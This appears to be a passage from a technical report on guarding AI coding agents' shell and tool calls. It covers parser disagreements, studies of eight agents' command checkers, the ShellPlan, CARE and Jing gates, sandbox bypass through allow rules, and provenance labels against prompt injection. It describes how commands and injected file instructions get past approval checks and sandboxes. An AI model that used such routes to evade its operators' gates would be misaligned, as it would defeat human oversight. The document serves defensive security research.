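A parse divergence is what this report calls a parser disagreement. Li compares words before expansion, so a variable with an unknown value doesn't count as a parse divergence. A utility divergence usually means that the gate has a mixed class, such as one that contains every call to a certain program. The section on dangerous differences inside one class gives those results. The state table has no counterpart to a confinement divergence because it assumes that permitting a call doesn't change the conditions under which the call runs.

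Each test has five steps:

1. Reset the workspace inside a Linux container that has no network access.
2. Give the command to the vendor's unmodified checker and record its decision.
3. Run the same command separately in bash 5.2 and record every program that starts.
4. Compare the files in the workspace and in selected places outside it with their earlier state.
5. Report a violation if bash caused a prohibited effect and the checker allowed the command.

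Comparing decisions with effects avoids having to translate each of the eight checkers' representations of commands, which range from lists of tokens to full syntax trees. Those translations could contain mistakes. Using the vendors' own code also means the results don't depend on Li having understood it correctly.

The method runs each command in one prepared state and one version of bash, so a command that is harmless there might not be harmless elsewhere. The study also doesn't count reading files outside the workspace as a violation. Such reads are the main concern in the running example, because the shield has to detect when the agent reads a secret.

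### What the study found in eight coding agents

Li found 17 separate root causes after merging variants of the same fault:

| Kind of root cause | Number |
|---|---|
| Parser disagreement | 7 |
| Program arguments, variables or redirections | 5 |
| Confinement, or a classifier that misses dangerous commands | 2 |
| Permissive default when no person is present | 2 |
| A rule that overrides a stricter decision | 1 |

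Parser disagreement was the most common kind of cause, but more than half of the causes would remain even if every checker parsed commands exactly as bash does.

One of the seven disagreements came from an open-source parser that several agents use. In two agents, the parser left a whole command out of the syntax tree, so the checker missed the command even when a rule explicitly denied it. Even a full parser can therefore misread a command, and one mistake in a shared library can affect several products at once.

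The six test suites contained 4,174 active inputs. The table gives the shares that the checkers allowed in four of them, under a policy that permitted only reading. The same three checkers had the highest rates in all four:

| Suite | Active inputs | Three weakest checkers | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published security advisories | 33 | 51.5% to 63.6% | 6.1% to 30.3% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 44.0% to 55.8% | 1.5% to 4.0% |
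| Adversarial templates | 968 | 42.7% to 45.9% | 0.9% to 9.3% |
| Automatic mutations | 2,685 | 28.0% to 48.7% | 3.6% to 10.3% |

These rates include every kind of violation, not just parser disagreement, but the wide gap on shell syntax suggests that design matters a great deal. Even a rate of 1.5% is too high for a security boundary if an attacker can keep trying, since one success may be enough.

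Li also had two language models drive the unmodified agents. Under rules that restricted what the agent could do, the prohibited effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials, and at least once in each of the seven agents that had such rules. The eighth ran in a mode that allowed shell commands by default. In most of these trials, Li told the model directly which command to run, so the results show that the faults exist in the complete products, but not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test on two agents, the instructions were in a file that the agent read, and the effect occurred in 12 of 18 trials.

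The sample covers versions from November 2026, all on Linux with one version of bash. It leaves out closed-source products whose terms prohibit automated testing, so the eight may not be typical. Li reported the new defects to the affected vendors and maintainers on 22 November and withheld the triggering text while they work on fixes, which may soon make some of these results out of date. Li also designed ShellPlan, a competing gate described in the section on executing only what was checked.

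The suites consist mostly of inputs that a person or program designed to cause trouble, so their failure rates don't measure how often a checker misreads a command in ordinary use. Recorded runs of agents fixing software bugs are better evidence of that. Three of the checkers would each have allowed about 350 commands from these runs, and nine of those commands changed a file. All nine changes happened because of what the program did, not because a checker misread the command. The sample is too small to rule out rare accidents, but it suggests that parser disagreements matter mainly when somebody is looking for them.

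People look for ways around the approval of shell commands. Li counted 171 public security advisories about such bypasses between July 2025 and October 2026, and 113 of them concerned a single open-source agent.

### A strict reading to permit and a broad one to refuse

If exact agreement on the whole language is out of reach, a checker can insist on it only where it grants permission. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends this for harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls. Because permission needs more evidence than refusal, one parser can't serve both purposes well, so Joshi proposes two:

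- The strict reader accepts a small grammar and rejects everything else. Within that grammar, it has to interpret every character exactly as every supported shell does.
- The permissive reader looks for anything the text might do, and the harness compares the operator's deny rules with its result.

The strict reader thus establishes that p(s) equals q(s) before the harness relies on p(s). The permissive reader needs only a plausible match.

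Suppose the operator allows `git status` and denies `git push`:

| Command | Strict reading | Permissive reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | exactly that command | nothing denied | permit |
| `git status $dir` | none, because of the variable | nothing denied | ask a person |
| `echo 'git push'` | `echo` with one argument | possibly `git push` | refuse |

The last command only prints two words, so refusing it is a mistake, though it does little harm. The harness could avoid this mistake by relying on the strict reading in this case, but then an error in the strict reader could also cancel a deny rule.

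Joshi prefers a small grammar of permitted forms to a list of forbidden syntax, because new syntax then triggers a request for approval instead of running by default. If every redirection triggered a request, people would get used to clicking yes, so Joshi suggests permitting a few harmless redirections, such as discarding output, and reading each of them exactly.

Reusing code can leave a harness with the wrong kind of reader. In one of the paper's examples, programmers wrote code to find the name of a command and later used the same code to approve commands without asking. The code was good enough for finding names, but nobody had designed it to establish what the shell would do. Joshi found similar problems well beyond shell commands, such as a prompt that describes tools the request doesn't include. Disagreement between two readers appears as a cause in 11 of the paper's 30 design decisions.

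Joshi tests the strict reader with what the paper calls near-miss tables. A program takes each form that the harness permits and inserts every control character and every space-like character at each boundary between words. It also tries peculiarities of the different shells. The harness must not permit, in any of its modes, a variant that it should ask about. This produces hundreds of strings for each permitted form, and the collection for shell dialects has over a thousand more. Programmers who extend the grammar must add a table for the new form. One reason is that a review of Joshi's harness once found that such an extension had introduced an error about which characters count as white space.

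Even so, Joshi reports that the rule doesn't yet hold in that harness. The paper gives no details of the failure, but a single counterexample is enough under its scoring rule, so the fault may be narrow. Joshi assessed the harness without a second reviewer, but an author has little reason to invent a failure of this kind. The result is a warning about near-miss tests, because they try variations on forms that programmers already have in mind.

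The other drawback is the number of questions a person must answer. Li's study didn't test Joshi's design, but it gives an idea of the trade-off. Li gave the checkers 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 commands that did more than read. Two checkers asked about or refused 17% and 23% of the harmless commands, and each allowed only two of the 316. Four other checkers stopped fewer than 4% of the harmless commands but allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316. The two stricter checkers were therefore much safer on these commands, but a person would have had to answer a question about roughly one in five of the harmless ones.

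### CARE and text that a parser cannot read

A checker also needs a policy for text that its parser rejects. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise. Its checker rewrites each command in a simpler form, parses it with the bashlex library, and adds up evidence of danger from the command's structure, programs and file paths and from a list of 139 known patterns. It allows commands that score below 0.15 and refuses those that score 0.35 or more. In the main test of 549 commands, 117 scored in between. CARE refused 94 of these directly because of strong evidence, and a language model judged the other 23.

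When the parser fails, CARE refuses the command only if its text contains a listed high-risk token. Otherwise it continues with the remaining evidence and may allow the command. This avoids refusing harmless commands just because the parser doesn't support their syntax. But it means CARE can allow a command that it couldn't parse, which a shield with an unclassified class would never do.

CARE treats unfamiliar programs similarly. A program outside its vocabulary adds 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 to the score, so CARE allows the command unless it finds another sign of danger. This is reasonable for a detector, but a shield can't use the result as a class.

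Liu and colleagues also tested how CARE handles different shells. They took 65 dangerous commands written for bash and wrapped them as commands for three other shells. One of these was BusyBox, a compact set of tools common on small devices:

| | bash | zsh | dash | BusyBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands detected | 89% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Parser errors | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decisions that differ from bash | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |

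Seven of the 65 decisions changed with each of the other shells, although the wrapped command was the same. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these changes to one set of similar commands whose arguments the parsers grouped differently. For BusyBox, they also mention built-in commands that behave differently from the standard ones.

Liu and colleagues write that CARE by default denies the commands counted in the 11% parser-error rate for bash, so they are not silent misses. But the two percentages in the bash column add up to 100, so either the detection rate excludes those denials or CARE didn't deny the commands, and it is unclear from the published figures which is true.

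CARE removes the wrapper before it parses a command, and the test compares CARE's decisions with each other, not with what each shell does. It therefore measures whether a wrapper changes CARE's decision, but not whether CARE parses commands as zsh or dash would. Since all 65 commands were dangerous, the test also can't show whether CARE would refuse harmless commands more often when they are written for those shells.

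In the main test, CARE detected 167 of 220 dangerous commands and wrongly refused 3 of 329 harmless ones, taking an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 90 harmless ones. CARE would be valuable as an additional defence, but as the only basis for permission it would let through about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues describe it as partial risk reduction that still needs a sandbox.

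In the main test, CARE's language model halved the number of harmless commands wrongly refused, from six to three, without missing any more dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues then tried 600 commands that another copy of the same model had written in response to requests for attacks. Without any checker, 74.8% of them ran successfully in a sandbox. That fell to 37.3% when CARE refused every unclear command, but was 52.5% when the model judged those that CARE didn't refuse directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too lenient because it was judging commands of the kind it would write itself. Escalating these commands to a person would avoid that weakness but cause more interruptions.

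## Executing only what was checked

A tool can avoid parser disagreements by parsing the text once, classifying the resulting structure p(s), and executing that same structure. There is then no second parse q(s) that could differ from the first.

Some of the tools described so far can already do this. The payment service receives the same 2,000 cents that the checker compared with the limits. `read_file` can read from a file that is already open, so later changes to the path have no effect. For SQL, and usually for URLs, only a weaker version is possible, because the receiving program accepts only text. The tool can print new text from the checked tree and send that. Printing removes comments and unusual spellings, so there are fewer ways for the two parsers to interpret the text differently, but a database server still parses the new text under its own settings.

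### Shell strings and argument lists

Linux starts a program through the `execve` system call, which takes the program's path and a list of arguments. `execve` gives no special meaning to quotation marks, semicolons or variables. The shell turns a line of text into such lists, so software that already has a list can skip the shell.

Python's *subprocess*, the documentation for the module that starts other programs, describes both methods. Suppose the variable `name` contains the file name `tea; date`:

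```python
subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])
```

The first line passes `wc -l tea; date` to a shell, which runs two programs. The second starts only `wc`, which looks for a file with a semicolon in its name. The module calls a shell only if the programmer asks for one, so an argument can safely contain any character that is special to a shell.

Passing arguments as a list doesn't prevent all later parsing. `wc` parses its own arguments and treats a file name that starts with a hyphen as an option. If the program in the list is `bash` and the next argument is `-c`, the argument after that is shell code. On Windows, the system call takes a single string, so Python joins the list and the new program has to split it again. Windows may also run a batch file in a shell, which, according to Python's documentation, can then parse the arguments by shell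 rules, without any escaping added by Python.

Argument lists also don't support pipelines, filename patterns or variables, which agents use often. Software that avoids the shell has to provide these itself or do without them.

### How ShellPlan builds and runs a plan

ShellPlan, which Li designed after testing the eight coding agents, provides some of them. It compiles a command written in a strict subset of Bash into a typed plan, checks the plan, and carries it out without starting a shell. A plan has one of five forms:

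```text
command
plan ;  plan     the second runs after the first
plan && plan     the second runs only if the first succeeds
plan || plan     the second runs only if the first fails
plan |  plan     both run at once, and the second reads the first's output
```

Each command consists of variable assignments, a program name with its arguments, and redirections in the order written. The program name must be literal text, so `$PAGER plan.md` does not compile. Arguments may contain variables, filename patterns and command substitutions, and the compiler turns each substitution into a smaller plan. ShellPlan doesn't support loops, conditionals or `cd`. It escalates any command it can't compile and gives a reason.

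The workspace search from the shell section needs rewriting to avoid `cd`:

```sh
timeout 10 grep -n 'release date' docs/plan.md | head -n 3 > docs/dates.txt
```

ShellPlan compiles it into a pipeline of two commands:

| Part | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | `timeout 10` | none |
| Assignments | none | none |
| Program | `grep` | `head` |
| Arguments | `-n`, `release date`, `docs/plan.md` | `-n`, `3` |
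| Redirections | none | output to `docs/dates.txt` |

The plan contains no quotation marks, because `release date` is already a single argument. ShellPlan then takes seven steps:

1. **Programs.** The operator's policy must permit every program in the plan, including those inside wrappers and substitutions. Shells, Python and programs that start other programs, such as `xargs`, always escalate.
2. **Arguments.** If ShellPlan has a specification for the program, the arguments must fit it.
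3. **Assignments.** A command may set only variables for language, time zone and display.
4. **Redirections.** Under a read-only policy, output may go only to `/dev/null`. A policy that allows workspace writes also accepts ordinary files in the workspace, but not git's own files.
5. **Expansion.** ShellPlan fills in variables, runs nested plans and matches filename patterns itself. It stops if the value of an unquoted variable contains pattern characters.
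6. **Second check.** It checks the final arguments against the specification and the deny rules again, and confirms that the program file lies outside the workspace.
7. **Launch.** It opens the redirection targets and starts each program through `execve`.

The example passes under a policy that allows workspace writes. Under a read-only policy, it fails at step 4.

The specifications list what a program may receive, and ShellPlan escalates everything else. The one for `sort` accepts options that control the order of the lines, but none that write to a named file or start another program. ShellPlan has specifications for 20 utilities, including `find` and six read-only subcommands of git. An early prototype without specifications launched only what it had parsed, but it still permitted 32 of 55 test cases in which ordinary inspection programs wrote files or started other programs. The finished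 version permitted none of the 55.

Step 6 is necessary because expansion can produce new options, for example when `*.txt` matches a file name that starts with a hyphen. At step 2, ShellPlan has only the pattern.

Git needs further checks because a repository's settings can name programs for git to run. ShellPlan looks up the settings with fixed read-only queries and starts git only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones. While git runs, no other command in the same pipeline may write a file through a redirection or run a program that has no specification, since either could change the settings after the check.

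### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, the single-interpretation theorem, has two parts. If ShellPlan doesn't admit a command at the first check, it runs none of the programs in it and opens none of its redirection targets. If it does admit the command, every process it starts directly is either a part of the plan that has passed the second check or one of the fixed queries. No part of the command's text reaches a shell in either case.

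The effect-containment theorem applies to an admitted plan if every program in it has a specification. Every process that runs is then part of the plan, a fixed query, or a helper started by trusted settings. Apart from files that those helpers write, the plan can write only to redirection targets that passed the checks, temporary files from `sort`, and git's index, which `git status` and `git diff` refresh.

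This second theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Trusted surroundings.** An attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files in the workspace. Programs and settings from outside the workspace, and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits, are trustworthy.
- **Specified behaviour.** A utility called within its specification writes no other files, starts no other programs except through trusted settings, and parses its options as the specification does.

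The second assumption covers the only parsing step left, in which `grep` parses the list it receives. Li tested part of this assumption on one set of program versions. For 1,213 options, ShellPlan and the utility agreed on whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round found nine disagreements. An operator would need to repeat the test after updating the utilities.

The theorems are about the model, so the program can still contain mistakes. Two rounds of code review and automated testing found 14 security flaws in earlier versions. In the third round, none of 21 active attacks succeeded under the policies that disallow workspace writes. With workspace writes allowed, ShellPlan failed to recognise one kind of prepared directory as git's own, so a command could change the settings in it. Li then tried 52 git commands on such a directory. Planted code ran in 20 cases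 under Bash and in none under ShellPlan, because ShellPlan's other git checks blocked it.

The effect-containment theorem doesn't cover programs without a full specification, such as `pytest`, `make`, `tar` and `npm`. If an operator permits them anyway, ShellPlan launches them with exactly the arguments it checked but doesn't limit what they do. `pytest`, for example, runs the project's own code, which the agent may have just written. Leaving aside git's index updates, 44 of the 398 steps admitted under a policy that permitted `pytest` had effects that the read-only rule prohibits, and `pytest` caused all 44.

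Neither theorem restricts which files a command reads. To enforce the rule about secrets, an operator would have to add a check that resolves the paths in the final arguments and sorts them into zones. ShellPlan makes this easier because those arguments contain no unexpanded variables or patterns.

### ShellPlan's security and cost

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active attack cases in Li's six suites. A gate that refused everything would get the same score, so the result means little without the cost:

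| Test | Result with ShellPlan |
|---|---|
| Active attack cases admitted | 0 of 4,174 |
| Commands that do more than read, admitted under a read-only policy | 0 of 316 |
| Eligible read-only commands escalated | 12 of 161 |
| Read-only steps admitted, SWE-bench Verified | 343 of 456 |
| Read-only steps admitted, OpenHands | 0 of 108 |

The 12 escalations are 7.5% of the harmless commands. The two strictest vendor checkers each stopped more than twice as many and still let through two of the 316, so ShellPlan did better on both measures. Li designed both the gate and the tests, but fixed the plan for the part on recorded runs (the last two rows) before carrying it out.

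ShellPlan admitted three quarters of the read-only steps in recorded attempts to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It escalated every command in recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, because each one began by changing to the project directory with `cd`. A single missing feature can therefore make a strict gate useless for one agent even though the gate works fairly well for others. Across both sets of recordings, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl`, which was not in the policy, caused 198 of the 221 escalations. Supporting both could raise the number of admitted steps from 343 to at most 541 of 564.

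Li also had ten models carry out tasks with and without a gate. No one was available to approve escalated commands, so those commands failed. Attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate, in 6 with a language model as the judge, and in none with ShellPlan. ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for the judge's.

The harmless tasks included four that deliberately asked for syntax ShellPlan doesn't support:

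| Models and tasks | Completed without a gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, ordinary tasks | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models, unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, ordinary tasks | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

In total, the frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan, and the smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33. Most of the loss came from the tasks with unsupported syntax. ShellPlan escalated at least one command in 54 harmless runs, and the models still finished 36 of those tasks, usually by rewriting the command. The smaller models were evidently worse at finding another way to finish a task after an escalation.

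ShellPlan has to reproduce Bash's behaviour, and it does so almost perfectly on the commands it admits. On SWE-bench Verified, all 343 commands that Li compared gave the same results as in Bash. ShellPlan also admitted 434 of 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with English descriptions. One of them exposed a mistake, which a short example reproduces:

```sh
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
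```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan prints `test=` because it gives the nested `cat` an empty input instead of the pipeline's. The other known mismatch occurs when the current directory's inherited name starts with two slashes. Bash's `pwd` prints both slashes, while ShellPlan prints one.

These mismatches don't make the class wrong, because it describes what ShellPlan itself will run. But the agent gets a wrong answer and may act on it.

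### Jing's gate for realised actions

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes a gate that leaves parsing to a separate component. This component, the realiser, turns a command into a typed record called a realised action, and the gate decides from the record whether to allow the action, ask a person or deny it. The record contains:

- a status that shows whether the realiser could read the command
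- the verb, such as copy or delete, and its operands
- the number of extra targets that expansion added
- each path, with the zone that it resolves to
- any variable assignments in front of the command
- a hash of the program file, if the command gives the program as a path

The test machine had five zones: the workspace, where only the gate protected files; an area that the agent's account could write to but the policy protected; an area that only the administrator could change; a writable area outside the workspace; and everything else. The second zone shows whether the gate is useful, because the operating system would have allowed the writes there.

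The realiser marks a command as undecidable if it contains a pipeline, a subshell or a command substitution, and the gate then withholds permission. This status has the same role as the unclassified class, and it must stay distinct from an empty result. In an earlier version, a command that failed to parse produced an empty list of arguments, so the gate found no target to reject. Jing corrected this by making the realiser report an error.

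A tool can also skip the realiser's parsing and send a typed operation with absolute paths. If a person approves an action, the gate issues a single-use credential tied to the verb, the full argument list, the files' identity numbers and a hash of the content, so a request that has changed since the approval fails.

The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly, both with and without a declaration of the files the action was meant to affect. Jing wrote both the rules and the cases, so this mainly shows that they agree. Mutation testing is more informative. Jing introduced 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests detected 46. Three of the four missed faults revealed gaps in the tests. One made the gate choose the least specific matching zone instead of the most specific. In the zone table for paths, the same fault would assign the passwords in `/usr/local/etc` to the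 system zone, and the shield would stay in the clean state after the agent read them.

The results were less clear for an older collection of 216 commands adapted from Windows. The gate allowed 30 commands that, according to the collection, it should have stopped. Jing attributes 20 of these to poor adaptation and the other 10 to the Windows rules protecting some directories by name, where this gate uses zones. Only those 10 could be weaknesses in the gate.

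Jing then ran 65 scripts to test whether the gate changes what happens on a real system. Without the gate, 25 harmful scripts had an effect the policy forbids, but none did when the gate was on and only a denial stopped a script. All eight harmless scripts still ran under that rule. When a question to a person also counted as a stop, the gate blocked all eight, because comments and other text the test generator had added triggered questions. It blocked none of them once Jing removed that text before the check.

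The gate checked each script's text, and the normal runner then executed the script. The gate and the runner therefore still read the script separately, unlike in ShellPlan. The gate also needed the script's contents, because the command that started the script contained only a file name.

The gate checks each statement in a sequence without keeping state from earlier ones, so if one statement changes `PATH`, the gate ignores the change when it checks the program name in the next. ShellPlan avoids this problem by rejecting both `cd` and assignments to such variables, which makes it less flexible. Jing's gate also models only files. It has no zones for network hosts, so it could not distinguish an internal fetch from an external one in the running example.

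### Narrow tools or a general shell

An operator can avoid most shell parsing by offering narrower tools. The table compares four designs, from the narrowest to the most general:

| Tool | Arguments | What the checker must establish | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_files` | a text and a directory | the directory's zone | any search option that the tool lacks |
| `run_program` | a program and an argument list | what the program does with those arguments | pipelines, patterns and redirections |
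| `bash` through ShellPlan | text in a strict subset | the same, for every command in the plan | loops, `cd` and other unsupported syntax |
| `bash` | any text | the same, plus everything the shell may do | nothing |

With `search_files`, the programmer has chosen the program and its options, so the agent supplies only two values. The checker can classify the call the way it classifies a path. But the earlier search, which saved its first three matches to a file, would need several calls or a new tool. A programmer has to anticipate each kind of task, which is practical for an agent that handles refunds but much less so for one that fixes software. The software agent may need a shell for unusual commands even if narrow tools cover its routine work.

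A tool with typed arguments may still pass text to another interpreter. A schema can confirm that the only argument to `run_sql` is a string, but that string is itself a program. `search_files` has the same problem if it inserts the search text into a shell command. The checker treats that text as data, and the shell then parses it as code. The operator therefore has to find out how each tool starts other programs, and if another interpreter will parse an argument, use that interpreter's rules to classify it.

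A tool called `run_tests` could take no arguments and still run any code in the project's tests, so no check of the call can limit what that code does.

### Why approval should not loosen the sandbox

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and network hosts a process may reach, and the same restrictions apply to every process that process starts. A check on the tool call can't enforce such restrictions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't see what happens once another program takes over. Anthropic writes that the sandbox boundary in Claude Code holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

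If the checker and the sandbox work independently, a harmful call succeeds only when the checker permits it and the sandbox fails to stop its effects, but if the checker's permission switches the sandbox off, a single mistake by the checker is enough for a harmful call to succeed.

According to OpenAI's documentation, an "allow" rule lets Codex run a matching command outside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI (2026) describes its own use of such rules for common harmless commands, such as viewing proposed code changes. This is convenient because some of these commands need network access that the sandbox blocks.

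Li measured the effect with the same 55 inspection-program cases that exposed flaws in ShellPlan's prototype. Inside Codex's read-only sandbox, none of them left a lasting change to a file. After Li added rules that allowed the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 qualified to run without the sandbox, even though the user had selected read-only mode. Live runs confirmed that Codex didn't start the sandbox for such commands. An operator who adds a rule to avoid approval prompts can therefore also remove the sandbox without noticing.

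Claude Code has a narrower link of this kind. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off. Some programs, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox at all, so operators need exceptions. For a program that needs to write to one more place, Anthropic recommends adding that directory to the sandbox's permissions instead of running the program outside, which keeps the other limits in force.

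NVIDIA recommends setting certain limits that no approval can override, such as a ban on changing the agent's own configuration files. It also advises against saving approvals, because permission for one legitimate change could later cover a malicious one. Users are then asked for approval more often, although a sandbox that allows ordinary work in the workspace without asking reduces the number of requests.

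ShellPlan never changes the sandbox it runs in. However, in Li's trial with Codex, it ran commands outside Codex's sandbox, under a separate account with few privileges. ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks in that trial, but Codex's sandbox would not have contained a mistake.

A sandbox can't replace the checker either. NVIDIA expects operating-system limits to make lists of forbidden commands largely redundant. Jing tested something close to this by expressing the gate's policy in AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what individual programs may do. Eight of the 25 harmful effects still occurred. One reason is that a program allowed to write in a directory can also destroy what is there. Unlike the checker, a sandbox that grants write access often can't distinguish an edit from a deletion.

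The sandbox may also cover only some of what the agent does. In Claude Code, it is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The file and web tools run outside it, so only the permission rules limit them, and a narrow tool can have less protection than a shell command. Programs that the agent software starts for its own purposes may bypass both the permission rules and the sandbox. Li found that Codex ran git at start-up, before the model had produced anything, and that git then ran a program named in an untrusted repository's settings, outside the sandbox. No gate could have checked this because there was no tool call. To cover such cases, the operator can run the entire agent inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests for Claude Code.

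## Dangerous differences inside one class

ShellPlan runs exactly the structure it has classified, so each call belongs to the class it gets. The rest of this section assumes that the checker reads every argument just as the interpreter does. Even then, a class can contain one call that the shield should permit and another that it should refuse, because the class leaves out the difference between them.

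### What a shield can do with a mixed class

Let x and y be two calls in class c, where x is harmless in state s and y is harmful in the same state. The shield receives only s and c, so it has to give both calls the same answer. Permitting c lets y run, while refusing c also blocks x.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the shield permits the class with probability p, it permits a share p of the harmful calls and blocks a share 1 − p of the harmless ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Suppose the agent is in the exposed state and attempts 100 internal fetches and 10 external ones, and all fetches share a class:

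| Shield's method | Internal fetches blocked | External fetches permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the class | 0 | 10 |
| Permit at random, half the time | about 50 | about 5 |
| Block the class | 100 | 0 |
| Split the class by host | 0 | 0 |

Ray proves a more general result for single decisions. For any fixed information about a call and any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of wrong refusals that no combination of rules and models using only that information can beat. More detailed information never raises this minimum, and can lower it only if the added detail is relevant. For example, splitting fetches by whether the address has an even number of characters would double the number of classes without lowering the minimum.

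Ray's result assumes that the shield's answers don't affect what the agent proposes. Over a whole task they do, because the agent tries something else after a refusal. Error rates measured on isolated calls may therefore not carry over to whole tasks.

The shield can also escalate calls in a mixed class to a person, who can look at the whole call and find out what it is for before deciding. But this depends on the person's attention. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites data showing that users approve 93% of requests to run commands. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who almost always say yes may stop reading closely.

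### Program names as classes

A checker that classifies shell commands by program name puts every call to `sort` in one class. Most of these calls only print lines in order, but `sort` also has an option that writes to a file and another that runs a different program. Many programs considered read-only have options like these.

Anthropic documents exceptions for programs on Claude Code's read-only list whose arguments can change what they do:

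| Program | Usual effect | What some arguments add | Claude Code's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | lists files | deletes or writes files, or runs commands | a general rule for `find` can't approve these actions |
| `sort`, `sed`, `git` | display text or project history | write files or run code | asks if the command has an unquoted filename pattern |
| `file` | identifies a file's type | opens further files named in an option | asks |
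| `ps` | lists running programs | prints their environment variables | asks |
| `docker`, read-only forms | shows containers | contacts a different Docker service | asks |

How Claude Code handles patterns in a command depends on the program. It runs `ls *.ts` without asking for approval because no `ls` option can write files. An operator can allow a particular `find` command to delete files by writing a rule that matches the command's full text, which creates a class with one member. This doesn't work if the command contains a `*`, because Claude Code then treats the rule as a pattern.

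The exception for `ps` concerns what the command reads. Environment variables often contain passwords, so in the running example a `ps` call that displays them should move the agent to the exposed state, even though the call changes nothing and names no file.

Li measured how well the eight coding agents' checkers handle such options, using the same 55 inspection-program cases that exposed the gaps in ShellPlan's prototype. Li based the cases on the programs' manual pages and used only programs that the policy allowed. The checkers split the commands into the same words as bash did, so better parsing would not have changed the results.

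The strictest of the eight checkers allowed 9 of the 55 cases, the next allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47. In 18 of the cases, the inspection program started another program, and those six checkers allowed between 8 and 16 of those 18. The harmful effects came from arguments that name an output file, options that run a command, and variables set in front of the program's name.

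Li chose the cases for their side effects, so the counts don't measure how often an agent would cause one by accident. Even so, the results show how hard it is to list the exceptions by hand, because the checker that allowed 20 cases already has guards for 15 individual programs and checks for paths outside the workspace.

One of the eight agents converts a program's output option into a file edit and applies its file rules to the result. The agent therefore uses the file's class instead of the program's, and treats the call like any other write to that file. In Li's 66 trials with live models under restrictive rules, this was the only check that stopped a test command sent exactly as written.

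Denylists have a related weakness because they match a command's spelling rather than its effect. Chen and Lin found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 denylists from GitHub missed commands with an effect the list targeted, and that completing such a list would require adding 217 commands on average.

A designer can test for both problems. Jing wrote 78 test cases for the gate described earlier. They check that commands with the same effect get the same decision even when spelled differently, and that commands with the same spelling get different decisions if their effects differ. The second check detects mixed classes. The test cases exposed three faults that an older collection of 313 cases had missed. Because of one fault, the gate made opposite decisions on the same request, depending on whether it arrived as a command or as a typed operation.

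### Identical calls that need different answers

Even a class with only one possible call can be mixed, because two calls can match character for character and still need different answers:

| What differs | First call | Identical second call |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a value | The user named the account to pay | A web page named it |
| Authorisation | A manager has approved the refund | The manager has withdrawn the approval |
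| Earlier calls | The invoice is unpaid | The agent paid it a minute ago |
| Contents of a file | `build.sh` is the version a person reviewed | The agent has since rewritten it |

No way of sorting the arguments can separate such pairs, so the checker needs information from outside the call. The designer can put a fact about one value, such as who supplied the account number, in the class, and a lasting fact, such as whether the agent has rewritten a script, in the abstract state.

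**Who supplied the value.** Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a system that labels the provenance of an argument, meaning where its value came from. There are six possible labels:

- the user named the value explicitly
- it comes from a trusted document that belongs to the task
- the agent derived it from the context of the task
- it comes from untrusted content that someone may have planted
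- the model generated it
- its source is unknown

ActGov also gives the argument one of ten roles, such as payment payee or calendar participant, and its rules define which sources are acceptable for each role. So even when the task allows payments, ActGov may refuse one because the account number came from an untrusted web page.

A language model labels each argument's source and role, and fixed rules make the decision. This limits what a mistaken or manipulated model can do, but if the model labels a planted account number as the user's own, the rules will still treat it as trusted.

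Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose agents often have to take legitimate instructions from third parties:

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without ActGov | 3.1% to 6.9% | 3.6% to 11.1% |
| Successful attacks with ActGov | 0% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Fall in harmless tasks completed, in percentage points | 4 to 14 | 0 to 17 |

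The other defences in the comparison also stopped most attacks, but on AgentDyn none of them completed more than 30% of the harmless tasks with any model, while ActGov completed 43% to 67%. AgentDyn is the harder test for labels of this kind because a value from outside content may be the one the user wants.

Two identical calls can differ in whether anyone authorised them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates this difference. (The first author is Huihao Jing, not the Jing who wrote the gate.) Its benchmark has 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as a refund, in four situations with exactly the same arguments. In two situations the evidence shows that the operation is authorised, and in the other two it isn't, for instance because somebody has revoked the permission. A reviewer that always permits or always refuses gets half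 of the answers right, and so does a shield that checks only the call, however fine its classes.

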